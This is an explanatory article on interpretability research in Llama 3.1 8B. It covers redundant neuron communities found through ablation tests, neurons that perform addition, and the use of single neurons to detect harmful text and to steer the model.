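Researchers ran about ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and used gradients to find the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next word. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to split the graph into groups called communities. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were important for more than a fifth of all prompts, and left them active in most of the tests.

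Shilov and colleagues tested each community on new prompts by measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an ablation. This is zero if the probabilities of all possible next words stay the same, and it grows as they change. A community had to pass three tests within some set of layers:

- ablating the community changes the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7);
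- ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, changes it little (at most 0.2);
- ablating the community and the other neurons together changes it a lot (at least 0.7).

The last test is needed because some layers barely matter for a given prompt. In such a layer, any group of neurons would seem sufficient, since removing the others does no harm.

One community has six neurons in six different layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". With these neurons, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". Without them, it prefers "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

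| Neurons ablated in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect. So the six selected neurons, together with four always-on ones, can stand in for all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers when the model chooses a word after "an". Removing only the six selected neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining neurons then push the model towards words that don't fit.

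### A necessary group with no necessary member

On 100 of these prompts, Shilov and colleagues tried every possible subset of the six neurons, with the rest of the MLP neurons in those layers ablated as before except for the always-on ones:

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the strongest and one partner | 0.65 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
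| None | 4.56 |

Removing any single neuron, even the strongest, has essentially no effect, but removing all six ruins the prediction. Shilov and colleagues compare this to redundant voting.

Suppose a model must choose between "essential" and "crucial", and six neurons each add 2 to the score of "essential" over "crucial". With all six, the score is 12 and the model gives "essential" a probability of more than 99.99%. With five, the score is 10 and the probability is still above 99.99%. With one neuron the probability is 88%, and with none it is 50%. Each neuron contributes equally to the score, but removing just one barely changes the probability because the other five already bring it close to 100%.

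A researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Ablating attention heads can mislead researchers in a similar way when one head compensates for another, but here no neuron has to change its behavior. This possibility weakens the argument that neurons are poor units because ablating a single one often does little. It also makes the individual neuron a less obvious unit, since the model depends on the group.

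Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may strengthen the same one or two directions in the residual stream, layer after layer. If the "an" community works this way, later layers may depend only on the total along a direction for "starts with a vowel", and it would matter little which neurons contributed to it. The direction would then be the shorter description of what the model uses, and the six neurons would describe how the model produces it. Nobody has tested this for the "an" community.

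Another community, which copies a name from earlier in the text, is less redundant and depends heavily on one neuron. Removing that neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model do such groups explain?

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities of neurons. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer. In a smaller version of the experiment, they shuffled the neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same, and about 3% of prompts still had a community that passed. The true communities therefore do much better than chance, but the 10.3% figure somewhat overstates their contribution.

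Calling these prompts "explained" is also generous, because a community may account for only one layer's contribution to a prediction, while attention and all the other layers keep working during the tests. The share of prompts explained falls to 8.7% if a community has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least 12. Communities limited to 16 neurons or fewer still cover about 6.7% of prompts, which is more than one might expect under the stricter size limit.

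The method seems to find mainly simple, routine operations. A language model sorted the communities from one setting of the clustering algorithm by function. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42% of the communities, and another 20% suppressed a particular word that the model under study would otherwise overuse. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that the communities explained. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and factual recall, accounted for about 3% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are only a rough guide.

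Some of the other 90% of predictions may also come from small groups of neurons that the search missed. It covered only the last position in each prompt, so it would miss a calculation whose early steps happen at earlier words. The clustering put each neuron in just one group at a time, although some neurons probably work in several. Behaviors that are rare in the training prompts are also hard to discover. Shilov and colleagues suspect that models use small groups of neurons only for common tasks that need exact answers, but they note that common tasks are also the easiest for their method to find.

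Small groups of neurons can do addition as well as complete phrases. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition in base 10. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their gradient scores. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 for plain addition and 14 of the 15 involved in weekday questions.

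The 28 neurons also fall into groups that track numbers with different periods, which connects them to the circles that Feucht and colleagues found in the same addition step. Explaining the step takes both kinds of unit, because a circle with a period of 10 describes what the model represents, and a group of neurons shows which parts of the network compute it.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

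A unit can also be useful without a full circuit. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons could replace tools that need training. They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons, based on the texts that activate each neuron, its automatic description and the words it promotes. Neither method required labeled examples or a second network.

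The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. That is a respectable result, since the classifiers had labels to learn from. A classifier is still the better choice when there are plenty of examples, but the neurons are more attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

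To steer the model, Shone and Dunlap added a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, which changed the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. This result is more relevant to what the network does than the detection result, because it is an intervention on the causal ladder rather than an association. But like amplifying an SAE feature, steering with a neuron doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

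In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Two other vectors each steered the model well towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards something unrelated to either. A direction can have different effects at different strengths, so successful steering at one strength isn't enough to establish what the direction represents.

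This may be partly because a vector's effect depends on how later layers respond to it. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. Hewitt's vectors are also a worst case because they were trained to have these strange effects, whereas Shone and Dunlap took theirs from the model's own weights. A neuron's vector is less likely to steer behavior by accident in this way, but researchers would still need to test it at several strengths and ablate the neuron on text where it is normally active.
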